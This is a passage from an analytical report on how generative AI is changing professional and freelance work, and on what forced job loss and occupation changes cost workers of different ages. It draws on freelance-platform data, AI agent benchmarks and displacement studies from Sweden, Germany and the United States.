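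Beginners have not simply replaced veterans, though. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the market as a whole. Clients can now do many of the smallest jobs themselves with a chatbot. The number of contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year, while the average payment per contract fell by 13%, so total spending on them grew by about 65%. Nearly half of AI-related projects in information technology called for expert-level experience.

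OpenAI's November 2026 report with Upwork, *Work at the Frontier*, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Both companies benefit if people believe this. Still, some established freelancers have gained. Huxiu describes an experienced marketing consultant who used AI to serve twice as many clients and charged 20% more per hour. Clients paid the consultant to be responsible for a result, whereas many translators and copywriters sell text that clients can now get almost free.

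Many freelancers have changed what they offer. According to Knowledge at Wharton, people who were already on one freelance platform before ChatGPT sent 51% to 62% fewer applications for nearly a year afterwards, although total earnings and contracts on the platform held steady. Copywriters and translators were much more likely than others to move into entirely new categories of work. Freelancers can do that by editing a profile, which is far easier than changing occupation is for an employee.

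Evidence from freelance sites probably overstates what will happen to employees, because much of a salaried editor's work isn't sold by the article. "Experience" on freelance sites also mostly means ratings and past contracts, which a 28-year-old can have.

### How older professionals describe the change

For *Concerns and Strategic Responses of Older Workers Navigating Generative AI in Bridge Employment*, Nayak, Gautam and Varanasi (2026) interviewed 21 Indian professionals aged 47 to 71 between January and March 2025. They included journalists, lawyers, content writers and product managers. All had moved or were moving into "bridge" work, which is paid work between a main career and full retirement.

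One of them, a senior content strategist, wrote banners and text messages for a marketing team. After his employer introduced an AI writing tool, his monthly workload fell from 1,000 pieces to 650. He believed managers were giving some of his work to the tool. Because he still had his job, a headcount would not show this loss of work.

A freelance writer in the study said he used to earn four or five cents a word, and younger people on the platform now offered to work for one cent. At that rate, a 1,000-word article would pay $10 instead of $40 to $50. One of his clients, who wanted large amounts of text and didn't care much about quality, no longer saw why he should pay when AI was free.

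Others found their experience still useful in different work. An illustrator moved into storyboarding for AI-assisted films, where he could sketch a scene quickly, scan it and have AI turn it into a 3D image. He thought someone who couldn't draw would take much longer to get the right picture from the software. A product manager planned to start a company in which AI agents would handle customer support while she raised money. Some participants, mostly those in work similar to their old careers, kept firm limits on which tasks they gave to AI, while people in new fields tended to experiment more.

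Twenty-one interviews can't show how common this is. Nayak and colleagues recruited through sites such as LinkedIn and Upwork and chose only people who had used AI tools for at least two years, so their sample would include few people who had given up looking for work. The interviews are more useful for showing how experience can lose value in a job that still exists.

### What AI can do with a whole professional project

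The tools in most of these studies answered questions or wrote drafts. Agents, which can use a computer for hours to finish a project, are a harder test of whether experience keeps its value. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on freelance projects that clients had already paid people to do. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and count it as a success only if it is at least as good.

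The best agent had a pass rate of 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rate of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, nearly twice that of Claude Opus 4.8, with up to 24 hours and usually up to $150 of computing for each project. Yanakiev (2026), a blogger on freelance work, found that this was still the highest score across the 240 projects on 7 September 2026. Companies have released newer models since, so the top score may well be higher now.

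AI's failures are often in the finishing. Asked to redesign an engagement ring, Fable 5 produced a much better model than earlier systems, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude. For a bathroom renovation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a picture convincing enough that a client who looked at nothing else would have accepted the work, but the 3D model was badly misshapen.

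An automated judge made the same mistake. The Center for AI Safety adjusted the judge until it agreed with human judges about older models' work, then tested it on work by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human judges passed 6.3% and 8.3%. Checking this kind of work means opening the files in professional software and looking at them as a client would, and AI was still weak at that. Such checking is much of a senior professional's job. The weakness may not last, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra completed computer tasks 1.9 times as fast as its predecessor on one benchmark and had special training for professional settings.

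Long tasks were no harder for the agents than short ones. The agents took minutes to finish some coding and digital art tasks that would take a person hours, but they could not reliably transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly. The time a task takes a person is therefore a poor guide to whether AI can do it, and the seniority of the person who usually does it probably is too.

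The index covers design, video, architecture, data analysis and similar work, but little of what accountants or financial analysts do. GDP.xlsx is a closer test of their work. Models must follow the evidence through a workbook, such as a company's financial model, and give an answer a professional could rely on. In the results that the data company Surge AI lists on its *DAYJOB* page, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, at 38.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 30.3%. An analyst who gave such work to AI in autumn 2026 would still have had to check all of it.

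The tests also omit some senior work, so high scores would not show how well AI does it. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in these tests are well defined and largely self-contained. The client's brief and the files come with the task. A senior consultant often has to work out what the client needs, get the files from someone reluctant to share them, and answer for the result a year later.

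*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* finds that, in American job advertisements, senior posts have a larger share of tasks that AI could speed up than junior or intermediate ones. Senior people spend much of the day writing, analysing and planning, all of which AI does well. Their advantage probably depends on the smaller part of the job spent checking, deciding and dealing with people. For now, combining human experts with AI seems to work best. Yanakiev cites Upwork's finding that adding a human expert to an AI agent raised completion rates by up to 70%.

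### Forecasts of displacement

Economists at Goldman Sachs have forecast that AI will displace 6% to 7% of American workers over about a decade. The consulting firm McKinsey forecasts changes of occupation rather than displacement, and expects 11 million people to need new careers by 2035.

According to OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), its framework for classifying occupations covers 148 million American jobs. Applied to that total, Goldman's forecast implies that about 9 to 10 million people would lose their jobs, or nearly a million a year. The job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026 ran at about a sixth of that rate, though such announcements miss many losses. Richmond's estimate that 18% of jobs face a higher risk of automation gives a larger figure, nearly 27 million, because it counts jobs at risk rather than expected losses.

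The pace matters, as it did in past declines. The same losses over three years would come to more than 3 million a year. The risk to a 45-year-old professional also depends on where the losses fall. If they were spread evenly over the workforce, the chance of displacement over the decade would be about one in fifteen. If they all fell on the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, the chance for a professional in that group would be about one in four.

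## What a forced change of occupation costs at different ages

For a professional who loses a job to AI, having to change occupation typically costs several times as much over ten years as finding another job in the same occupation. Age also affects the cost, but most researchers have studied age and changes of occupation separately, and the main studies give no single figure for a 45-year-old who has to switch.

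### How researchers measure the cost of losing a job

Comparing someone's pay before and after a layoff is misleading, because the pay would have changed anyway. A 28-year-old would probably have had raises, and a 61-year-old might have cut back their hours. Economists therefore match displaced workers with similar people who kept their jobs and follow both groups for years. Workplace closures make the best test because they affect all staff, whereas an employer that dismisses only some may pick the ones it values least.

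In *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets*, Athey, Simon and colleagues (2026) used Swedish records to study about 180,000 people who lost their jobs in 21,000 workplace closures between 1997 and 2014. These people were aged 24 to 60 and had spent at least three years at the workplace. The researchers matched each one with three people at surviving workplaces who had similar ages, schooling, earnings histories, industries and local job markets. They left out cases in which 30% or more of the staff moved together to one new workplace, since the business had probably reorganised rather than closed.

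They express each person's annual earnings as a percentage of what that person earned in the year before the closure, and count people without work as earning nothing. Then:

loss in a given year = average for the matched workers − average for the displaced workers

Athey and colleagues found that displaced workers earned less than matched workers who had not been displaced. The gap averaged 24% of previous pay in the first year and was still 8% after ten years. In the first year, 13% of the displaced workers had no earnings, compared with 3% of the matched workers.

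The earnings gap between displaced older workers and a comparison group of similar workers can shrink even if the displaced workers don't recover. Among the tenth of workers who lost the most, which includes many older people, much of the later narrowing came from falling earnings in the comparison group. Someone who loses a job at 57 can appear to catch up by 64 because similar workers have stopped working.

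In *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries*, Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2023) used the same method to compare how much people's earnings fell after they lost a job in seven European countries. Earnings losses were smallest in Sweden and Denmark. They were about three times as large in Italy, Spain and Portugal, mainly because fewer people there found work again.

### Returning to the old occupation or leaving it

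The Swedish average mixes people who went back to the same kind of work with people who did not. Huckfeldt (2022), in *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions*, separated the two groups using an American survey that followed the same households from 1968 to 1997. The comparison group was workers who had not been dismissed in the previous ten years.

People who found a new job in their old occupation earned 21% less than the comparison group in the year they lost the job. A year later the gap was 6.4%, and after that it was too small to detect. People who changed occupation earned 42% less in the year of the job loss and still earned about 10% less ten years later.

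Most of the switchers' lasting loss came from lower hourly pay. Their hours recovered after a few years, but their hourly wage was 18% below the comparison group's in the year after the job loss and still about 10% below it a decade later. This is typical of the United States. Deelen et al. (2018) note that American studies mostly trace the losses to lower wages in the new job, while studies from many European countries find that fewer people return to work, but those who do lose almost nothing in wages.

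The direction of the switch matters a great deal. Huckfeldt also used the federal surveys of displaced workers from 1984 to 2018, which included nearly 25,000 people who had lost a full-time job and found another. The reference group for the estimates is white male college graduates who lost their jobs outside a recession, a useful group here because many were professionals. About half of them changed occupation, with roughly 27% of the group moving to one that pays less on average and 25% to one that pays more.

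Workers who found a new job in the same occupation earned about 5% less per week than in their old job. Those who moved to a higher-paying occupation earned about 4% less, which is not statistically different, while those who moved to a lower-paying one earned about 17% less. Changing occupation therefore seems to do little harm when the new occupation pays better. An average for everyone who switches hides the difference between an editor who becomes a marketing manager and one who becomes a receptionist.

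Huckfeldt finds little sign that the move to a lower-paying occupation is temporary. People who had lost their jobs more than two years before the survey were about as likely to be in one as people who had lost theirs recently.

Recessions raise the chance of a downward move by about three percentage points. Among people surveyed more than two years after losing a job, a downward move cost an extra 12% of weekly earnings if they had lost the job in normal times and an extra 18% if they had lost it in a recession. An employer that used a downturn to replace staff with software would therefore be dismissing them when losing a job reduces earnings most.

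Some switchers would probably have earned less even if they had found a job in their old occupation, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the switch itself. Employers may turn down weaker candidates for skilled jobs, and those candidates then look for less skilled work. Huckfeldt's model works this way, with employers becoming choosier in recessions. But Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers showed that survey coders often record a change of occupation where there was none. As a result, some people who stayed are counted as switchers, which makes the gap look smaller than it is.

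### Ten years of earnings on two paths

Two accountants illustrate Huckfeldt's estimates. Each earned $100,000 and would have kept earning that, after inflation, if their employer had not closed. One found another accounting job, and the other changed occupation.

Huckfeldt found that workers who switched occupation lost 42% of their annual earnings in the year they lost their job, and were still earning about 10% less after ten years. For the year after the job loss, the closest figure is an 18% fall in hourly pay. Hours were also still lower than before, so the example assumes a 20% loss of annual earnings that year, shrinking by the same amount each year until it reaches 10%.

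| Years after the job loss | Same occupation | New occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $79,000 | $58,000 |
| 1 | $93,600 | $80,000 |
| 2 | $100,000 | $81,100 |
| 5 | $100,000 | $84,400 |
| 10 | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| Total lost, years 0 to 10 | $27,400 | $192,000 |

*Source: calculated from Huckfeldt's estimates, with the assumption described above.*

The accountant who stays in the occupation loses about a quarter of a year's pay, while the one who switches loses nearly two years' pay, seven times as much. Most of that larger loss comes after the first year. Even if the switcher's loss shrank to 10% by the second year, the total would still be $152,000.

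These paths are averages for American workers of all ages and education levels in a period that ended in 1997. The switchers include people who moved to better-paid occupations, so someone who moves down would probably do worse than the table suggests. The paths also cover only people who found work, and an accountant who never gets another job loses far more.

### When the old occupation has changed

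An accountant has to get hired as an accountant again to avoid the outcomes in the right-hand column. *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (Braxton and Taska, 2023) offers an explanation for why that can be difficult even when the occupation still has vacancies.

"Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss" uses the text of nearly all American online job advertisements to measure how much employers' demand for computer and software skills grew in each occupation between 2007 and 2017. It combines this measure with the federal survey of displaced workers and finds that earnings fell most for people who lost jobs in the occupations where that demand had grown fastest. The paper estimates that technological change accounts for 45% of the decline in earnings after job loss.

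The mechanism depends on new jobs requiring skills that existing jobs may not. Someone who has been in a job for fifteen years may do it well without the newest software, because colleagues handle that part or the employer has not bought it. The newly created jobs described in the advertisements do require it. The gap in skills does little harm until a layoff, when the person has to compete for the new jobs. Those who lack the skills move to an occupation that can still use what they know but pays less for it. In a short summary also called *Technological change and the consequences of job loss*, Braxton and Taska add that workers leaving the most changed occupations drive the result.

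Kogan and colleagues found that new tools can reduce the pay of people who keep working in an occupation. Braxton and Taska's result suggests that a layoff can cause the same kind of loss all at once. The same gap in skills may be one reason people who lose AI-exposed jobs now take longer to find work.

The 45% figure describes software in general before 2017, and AI could have a different effect. A language model that anyone can operate in plain English might be easier to learn than a specialised accounting package. But if employers start asking for experience supervising AI agents, a displaced accountant who has never done it would be in the position Braxton and Taska describe.

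### Older workers lose more, but people of the same age differ widely

To find out who loses most, Athey and colleagues used a machine-learning method called a generalized random forest. It splits workers into two groups by a characteristic such as age or industry, choosing the split that makes the groups' losses differ most, and then keeps splitting the resulting groups in the same way. It repeats this process 2,000 times on random portions of the data and combines the results. The researchers predicted each person's loss using only data from other closures, so the prediction could not reflect what had happened at that person's own workplace.

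The tenth of workers with the largest predicted losses lost 46% of their earnings in the first year, while the tenth with the smallest predicted losses lost 5.9%. Over seven years, the first group lost almost two years' pay in total, and the second lost a little over four months' pay.

People with large and small losses differed most in age and schooling. Older workers lost more at every level of schooling, and people with less schooling lost more at every age. Young workers with at least a bachelor's degree lost less than 10% of their earnings in the first year, while older workers who had not finished high school lost more than 40%. In a separate part of the data, the oldest quarter of displaced workers lost 33% and the oldest twentieth lost 43%, compared with 22% for displaced workers overall.

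But age and schooling leave much of the difference in losses unexplained. The researchers sorted people into 80 combinations of the two. Within nearly every combination, their method identified one quarter of workers that lost more than 30% and another quarter that lost less than 15%. The hardest-hit quarter of 30-year-old graduates lost more than the least affected quarter of 55-year-olds with only compulsory schooling.

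Much of the remaining difference came from where people lived and what industry they worked in. Losses were smaller in cities, in growing industries and outside manufacturing, and larger for people with routine jobs or long service. Given these results, a 50-year-old analyst in Stockholm could easily lose less than a 35-year-old bookkeeper at a small-town factory. Even among people who lost their jobs in the same closure, the hardest-hit tenth lost 40% and the least affected tenth lost 12%.

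In the Swedish results, displaced workers in every group were about 20 percentage points more likely to end up in a new industry. Among those who didn't switch, workers in the groups with small losses more often returned to their old industry, while those in the hardest-hit groups mostly had no job. Very few people in any group moved to another region for work. For someone who can't return to their old line of work, the realistic alternative to a worse-paid occupation may therefore be no job.

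### Whether losses jump at forty

Most studies group workers into age bands, which makes a sudden change at a particular age hard to see. *Social Security and Life-Cycle Variation in the Cost of Job Loss* (Leenders and Wallenius, 2025) instead estimates losses separately for each age from 25 to 65. It uses German social security records from 2005 to 2017 for men who lost jobs in mass layoffs at workplaces with at least 50 employees.

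A man who lost his job at 30 earned 32% less after one year than he would have if he had kept it, and 20% less after five years. For a man who lost his job at 55, the losses were 46% and 41%. Between the first and fifth years, the younger man recovered more than a third of his initial loss and the older man about a tenth.

These figures show a general rise in losses with age and no break at forty. If the rise were perfectly even, a 40-year-old's loss would be about 38% after one year and 28% after five, each less than one percentage point more than a 39-year-old's. Losing a job at 41 is not much worse than at 38, but considerably worse than at 30.

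The Swedish study supports this. Athey and colleagues used an algorithm to find a simple rule, based on two characteristics, for identifying the workers with the largest losses. The rule for selecting about a tenth of displaced workers included everyone over 59, plus people aged 51 to 58 in highly routine jobs. The algorithm could have set a cut-off at forty but did not. This suggests that very large losses are more common among people in their fifties and early sixties, though people in their forties may also be harmed.

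The reasons for the rise include specialised skills, fewer working years in which to recover, and the way employers treat older applicants.

### The evidence for a U-shape

In *Age and the U-Shaped Cost of Job Loss*, Bartal, Becard and Bertheau (2024) argue that workers in their twenties lose more than workers in their thirties, so a graph of losses by age is U-shaped rather than steadily rising. They find this shape in data from the United States, Germany and Brazil.

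Their measure is the total earnings a displaced worker loses over 10 to 20 years, depending on age, divided by what the worker would have earned over that time. Later losses are discounted at 5% a year, so $10,000 lost ten years from now counts as about $6,100. By this measure, the accountant in the example who stayed in the occupation lost about 3% of ten years' earnings, and the one who switched lost about 18%.

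Bartal and colleagues built a model that reproduces the American pattern. In it, workers displaced at 25 lose up to 15% of their long-term earnings, compared with about 10% at 35, 17% at 45 and 25% at 55.

Young workers lose a large share of their earnings because they miss the years when pay rises fastest. Suppose a 25-year-old earns $50,000 and gets a raise of $3,000 every year, while a 45-year-old earns a steady $100,000. Each is out of work for one year and then carries on from where they stopped. Over ten years, the 45-year-old loses $100,000, or 10% of the $1,000,000 they would have earned. The 25-year-old loses $50,000 in the first year and is then always one raise behind, which costs another $27,000 over the next nine years. The total of $77,000 is less than the older worker loses, but it is 12% of the $635,000 the younger worker would have earned.

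The 45-year-old's loss continues after the new job starts, because some of their knowledge was useful only to the old employer. In the model, this and the difficulty of getting hired make losses rise again with age from the late thirties.

The argument over the U-shape is mostly about people in their twenties. Bartal and colleagues agree with the Swedish and German researchers that a worker loses more at 45 than at 35, and more again at 55. But if losses are smallest in the mid-thirties, as Bartal and colleagues find, a worker turning forty has just left the age at which losing a job does the least harm, and the increase can feel sudden even though it is gradual. The American data behind the U-shape can't show whether losses jump at forty, because they group workers into ten-year age bands, two of which meet there.

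### Four decades of jobs lost to technology

Closures and mass layoffs happen for many reasons, but in April 2026 the Goldman Sachs economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels looked specifically at people who had lost jobs in occupations that technology was shrinking. They identified the occupations with the steepest technology-driven falls in employment in each decade since 1980, then followed more than 20,000 people in two long-running federal surveys, one of people born in the 1950s and 1960s and one of people born in the 1980s (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects*).

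Workers from these occupations took about a month longer to find a new job than other displaced workers, and their earnings fell by over 3% more when they returned to work. Over the next ten years, their real earnings grew by nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never lost a job, and by 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. Many had moved down to more routine jobs that required less analysis and interaction with people. This agrees with Huckfeldt's finding that downward moves account for most of the cost.

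Mei and Rindels found that younger, college-educated and urban workers lost only about half as much over the decade as other workers displaced by technology. Wallace reports in *Losing your job to AI doesn’t just lead to unemployment* that people who had spent less time in their old jobs also did better. The younger workers changed occupation more readily and often moved into more analytical work.

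This seems to contradict the U-shape, in which the youngest workers lose more than those in their thirties. The age bands may partly explain the difference. Mei and Rindels describe workers aged 25 to 35 as early in their careers, and that range runs from the high left side of the U to its lowest point. Workers displaced at those ages also had losses beyond earnings. They built up less wealth, largely because they bought homes later, and were less likely to be married at any given age.

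The Goldman study's evidence on the ten years after a job loss at 45 comes entirely from people born in the 1950s and 1960s, who reached that age between 1995 and 2014. People born in the 1980s could have had ten years of follow-up only if they lost their jobs by their mid-thirties. The older workers lost their jobs to technologies other than generative AI, but Mei's later analysis of AI-exposed jobs found a delay in finding work of about the same length.

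### Putting age and switching together

Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers found that older people change occupation less often than younger people after unemployment. Yet job loss costs older workers more, so changing occupation cannot be the only thing that makes it expensive.

Two explanations seem likely. Older people who switch may be more likely to move down, as Goldman's finding about younger workers moving up suggests. Older people also spend longer out of work, and some never go back, which costs more than any change of occupation. Huckfeldt's estimates do not separate switchers by age, and the Swedish and German studies do not separate losses by change of occupation, so it isn't possible to say how much each contributes. The $192,000 loss in the example is probably too low for a 50-year-old switcher and may be too high for a 33-year-old.

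### What happened to people who lost jobs between 2023 and 2025

The most recent American figures come from a January 2026 survey, reported in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026). Between 2023 and 2025, employers displaced 3.3 million long-tenured workers, meaning those who had held their jobs for at least three years. That was 746,000 more than in the previous survey, which covered 2021 to 2023. The table shows what the 3.3 million were doing when surveyed.

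| Age | Employed | Unemployed | Not in the labour force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–54 | 72.9% | 18.1% | 9.0% |
| 55–64 | 57.3% | 21.8% | 20.8% |
| 65 and over | 38.6% | 12.4% | 48.9% |

*Source: Bureau of Labor Statistics.*

The first two rows differ mostly in how many people had stopped looking for work. The survey can't show whether outcomes change at forty, because it puts 27-year-olds and 52-year-olds in the same age band.

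People who lose a full-time job and find another are now less likely to match their old pay. In the 2026 survey, about 49% of those who reported their earnings earned at least as much as before, and 27% earned at least 20% less. In the January 2024 survey, about 62% earned at least as much as before. These figures leave out another 349,000 people who had lost full-time jobs and were working part-time or for themselves, many of whom probably earned less too.

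The survey has no comparison group, so these figures can't be compared directly with the Swedish or German losses. A person whose new job pays the same as the old one counts as having lost nothing, even if the old job would have brought three years of raises. The Bureau also does not break down the pay results by age. The fall from 62% to 49% is probably partly due to the end of the hiring boom that followed the pandemic, when employers competed for staff and displaced workers could be choosier.

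### Whether a degree reduces the loss

Athey and colleagues find that more educated workers in Sweden lost less at every age, and Goldman's economists find that American college graduates' losses were about half as large as other workers'.

The federal survey is less encouraging for professionals. It groups workers by occupation rather than education, but most people in professional and managerial jobs have degrees. Among workers who lost jobs they had held for at least three years, 65.3% of professionals and managers were employed again in January 2026, compared with 65.2% of service workers and 65.3% of production and transport workers. When workers with shorter service are included, the rate is 71.3% for professionals and managers and 67.6% overall. The advantage professionals and managers have in finding work therefore seems to disappear among those with longer service, a group that includes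 most mid-career professionals.

In professional and technical services, which include law, accounting and consulting firms, 31% of the long-tenured workers who had lost jobs were unemployed at the time of the survey, compared with 18.3% across all industries.

Both results could be true, because a graduate may take as long as anyone else to find work and still end up with a better-paid job. But a degree does not prevent a move down. Huckfeldt estimates that about a quarter of the college-educated men in the reference group made one.

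The Swedish and Goldman results also come from decades in which technology mostly replaced routine work. Graduates who lost jobs could move into analytical work, which computers made more valuable, and Mei and Rindels give this as a reason for the graduates' smaller losses. AI can do much analytical work, so a degree may help less than it did then.

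## Lost skills, fewer years to recoup and household commitments

A displaced accountant who moves to another occupation earns less partly because some of their knowledge is of no use to the new employer. The longer they have worked in accounting, the more of this knowledge they stand to lose, and the fewer working years they have left to make up the lost earnings. People in midlife also tend to have more bills they can't postpone. Employers' reluctance to hire older applicants adds to the difficulty, but these problems would remain even if every employer ignored age.

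### What years in one occupation are worth

Skills specific to an occupation raise pay in that occupation but add little or nothing to pay in others. Kambourov and Manovskii (2009), in *Occupational Specificity of Human Capital*, estimate that Americans with five years in an occupation earn 12% to 20% more than otherwise similar people who are new to it. Once they account for years in the occupation, years with the same employer or in the same industry make little difference to pay. By this estimate, an analyst who earns $100,000 after five years would earn only about $83,000 to $89,000 as a newcomer to an occupation with similar pay.

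In *Displacement Effects in Manufacturing*, Helm, Kügler and Schönberg (2022) find in German records that each further year in an occupation adds less to pay than the one before. Someone with twenty years in accounting therefore has more to lose than someone with five, but not four times as much.

Part of the pay gain may come from who stays in an occupation, rather than from skill learned there. People who are bad at an occupation tend to leave it, so those who have stayed ten years include many who were always good at it. Studies that try to adjust for this reach different estimates of how much of the extra pay remains.

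### Which skills move with the worker

Gathmann and Schönberg (2008), in *How General is Human Capital?*, measured how much of the knowledge gained in one occupation is useful in others by comparing the tasks people do. They used four German surveys, each of about 30,000 employees, which asked whether people did any of nineteen tasks, such as repairing, teaching or negotiating. They then calculated the distance between occupations with the same cosine formula that Manning and Aguirre use for skills. Printers and paper-makers were closest, at 0.002, and bankers and unskilled construction workers were furthest apart.

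They then followed West German men who started work in or after 1975, using social security records up to 2001. For graduates, skill gained at work raised pay by about 36% over the first ten years. Nearly half of this came from general experience, which is useful in any occupation. About 14% came from skill useful only in the man's current occupation, and the remaining 40% from skill that carried over to similar occupations but not to very different ones. In the version published in 2010, Gathmann and Schönberg attributed up to 52% of pay growth to this last kind of skill.

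A graduate who lost his job after ten years in an occupation would earn 12.3% less if he moved to a similar one and 30.1% less if he moved to a very different one. Both figures can be reproduced from two of their estimates:

loss of pay ≈ years in the occupation × (1.0% + 2.3% × distance)

Here distance runs from 0, for occupations with the same mix of tasks, to 1, for the two that differ most. Ten years and a distance of 0.1 give a loss of 10 × (1.0% + 0.23%) = 12.3%, while the same ten years and a distance of about 0.87 give 30%. With five years instead of ten, the losses would be half as large.

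The formula would predict losses of 25% to 60% for a 48-year-old with twenty years in one occupation, but it shouldn't be applied to that case, because most of the men had worked for less than eight years and it doesn't account for the flattening that Helm and colleagues find. It also leaves out the loss of a job that suited the person, so the 12% and 30% are probably too low for the men it does cover.

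Poletaev and Robinson (2008), in *Human Capital Specificity*, also find that displaced American workers' pay falls most when they move to a job that uses a different and smaller set of skills. Changing occupation or industry matters less in itself.

Professionals in exposed occupations, such as accountants, lose least by moving to the most similar work, but Fan found that occupations relying on cognitive skill tend to be exposed to AI together. Moving to an occupation different enough to avoid that exposure would probably mean a loss closer to 30% than 12%.

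### Skills that have already gone out of date

An occupation can also change so much that long experience no longer matches what employers want. Ivanov (2024), in *This Job Ain't What It Used to Be*, measured how much the mix of tasks changed within each of 179 occupations in Germany. The work of child care professionals hardly changed over several decades, while that of biological technicians changed a great deal between 1975 and 1990.

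Ivanov looked at people who lost their jobs when a workplace closed, and calculated how much their occupation had changed since they entered it. Those whose occupations had changed most lost up to 90% more earnings than similar people whose occupations had stayed the same (for example, up to $38,000 rather than $20,000). To check that the closures caused the losses, Ivanov compared these workers with people in the same kinds of occupation who had kept their jobs.

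Most of the extra loss came from longer unemployment and from changing occupation. People who found another job in the same occupation had no systematic extra loss. This fits Braxton and Taska's finding that American workers lost the most when employers' demand for software skills had grown fastest. In both countries, the difficulty seems to be returning to the same occupation.

Ivanov controls for age and for years in the occupation, so age alone doesn't explain the extra loss. Still, someone who became an editor in 2003 has worked through more of the changes than someone who started in 2020. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its data on tasks end in 2011. It also counts only each worker's main task, so it misses smaller changes and probably understates the effect.

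### Losing a job that fitted well

People often try several jobs before finding one that suits them. An editor's third job may be at a magazine whose subject she knows, with a manager who lets her work independently. Economists call this a good match, and losing the job ends it even if she stays in the same occupation.

Pay may also rise with seniority, meaning years with one employer, though economists have disagreed since the 1980s about how much. Topel (1990), in *Specific Capital, Mobility, and Wages*, finds that ten years with an employer raise a typical American man's wage by over 25%. Altonji and Shakotko (1985), in *Do Wages Rise With Job Seniority?*, find a small effect and attribute most pay growth to general experience and to moving between jobs until workers find a good one. Altonji and Williams, in the later *Do Wages Rise with Job Seniority? A Reassessment*, trace the disagreement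 mainly to differences in data and method. Their own estimate falls between the two, and they think it is still too high.

The table applies the three estimates to someone who earns $130,000 after ten years with the same employer.

| Study | Pay increase from ten years' seniority | Amount of a $130,000 salary due to seniority |
|---|---|---|
| Topel | 25% | $26,000 |
| Altonji and Williams | 12% | $13,500 |
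| Altonji and Shakotko | 7% | $8,300 |

*Source: calculated from the three studies' estimates.*

A displaced worker loses both seniority pay and a good match, so the dispute matters more for how the loss could be remedied than for its size. Seniority pay returns only with time, but a worker who finds the right employer can regain a good match sooner.

Recent studies disagree about whether displaced workers lose more from the end of a good match with their employer or from leaving an employer that paid everyone well. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2020), in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, find that losing the match explains more than half of the fall in wages, while leaving a well-paying employer explains 17%. Although 70% of the displaced workers moved to employers that paid staff at least as generously, they still earned less.

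Helm and colleagues find that the employer matters more than the match. They studied men who lost jobs in German manufacturing through mass layoffs between 1988 and 2007, and about half of the fall in their wages came from leaving an employer that paid everyone well. They think the match counted for more in Lachowska and colleagues' study because its workers were more highly skilled. In their own study, six years after the layoff, the loss of a high-paying employer explained nearly 80% of the fall in wages for the third of men with the lowest earning power and about 25% for the third with the highest. The high earners lost more in match quality. Mid-career professionals are more like the high earners, though few of them work in factories.

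Jung and Kuhn (2017) model the American job market in *Earnings Losses and Labor Mobility Over the Life Cycle*, and the match between worker and job again matters most. About 3% of workers between 30 and 50 leave their employer each month. If everyone were equally likely to leave, the average worker would have been in the job for less than three years, but at age 50 the average is eleven. Some people must therefore change jobs often while many others hardly ever do, and well-paid jobs are the most stable. In the model, more than 85% of the real cost of displacement comes from losing one of these stable, well-paid jobs, and the rest from lost skill.

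Jung and Kuhn also calculate that up to 30% of the usual estimated cost of displacement comes from the choice of comparison group. Many studies compare displaced workers with people who kept their jobs for some years afterwards, and those people were probably in unusually secure jobs to begin with. The American figures behind the U-shaped cost of job loss are based on such a comparison, with workers who stayed with their employer for two more years.

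The size of the layoff matters too. Swedish employers who cut staff generally have to dismiss the most recent arrivals first. *Reconsidering the Cost of Job Loss* (Cederlöf, 2025) uses this rule to compare people who narrowly lost their jobs with people who narrowly kept them. Only people displaced in mass layoffs had permanent losses, while those displaced in smaller layoffs recovered fully. An editor whose publisher cuts one post may therefore do better than most displacement studies suggest. But if many publishers each cut one post in the same year, she would face much the same competition as after a mass layoff.

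Bartal and colleagues find a larger role for lost skill, at least among older workers. When they change their model so that workers can take all their skills to a new job, the cost of job loss falls steadily with age instead of rising after the thirties. But they assume that the share of skill a worker can't transfer rises ever faster with age. Their model also doesn't include differences in how well workers and jobs match, so it would count the loss of a good match as lost skill. The two models may differ less in how much 50-year-olds lose than in how they classify the loss.

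### Fewer years to earn back the cost of retraining

A person can replace lost skill by retraining, but the benefit lasts only as long as their working life. Suppose a course takes a year and a half, costs $20,000 and leads to work that pays $15,000 a year more than the person would otherwise earn. With later gains discounted at 3% a year, the value today of the whole gain is:

gain = $15,000 × (1 − 1.03⁻ⁿ) ÷ 0.03

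where n is the number of working years left. For someone who plans to stop at 65, that gives about $322,000 at age 30, $223,000 at 45 and $128,000 at 55.

The main cost is the pay the student gives up. A 30-year-old who earns $80,000 gives up $120,000, for a total cost of $140,000. A 45- or 55-year-old who earns $130,000 gives up $195,000, for a total of $215,000. The last two columns of the table show what happens if the new skill loses all its value after ten years.

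| Age | Pay now | Cost | Gain to age 65 | Net result | Gain if the skill lasts ten years | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $80,000 | $140,000 | $322,000 | +$182,000 | $128,000 | −$12,000 |
| 45 | $130,000 | $215,000 | $223,000 | +$8,000 | $128,000 | −$87,000 |
| 55 | $130,000 | $215,000 | $128,000 | −$87,000 | $128,000 | −$87,000 |

If the skill lasts, retraining clearly pays off at 30, barely pays off at 45 and doesn't pay off at 55. The small surplus at 45 depends on the assumption that the extra pay starts at once. If it starts only after the course, the gain drops to about $201,000, less than the cost.

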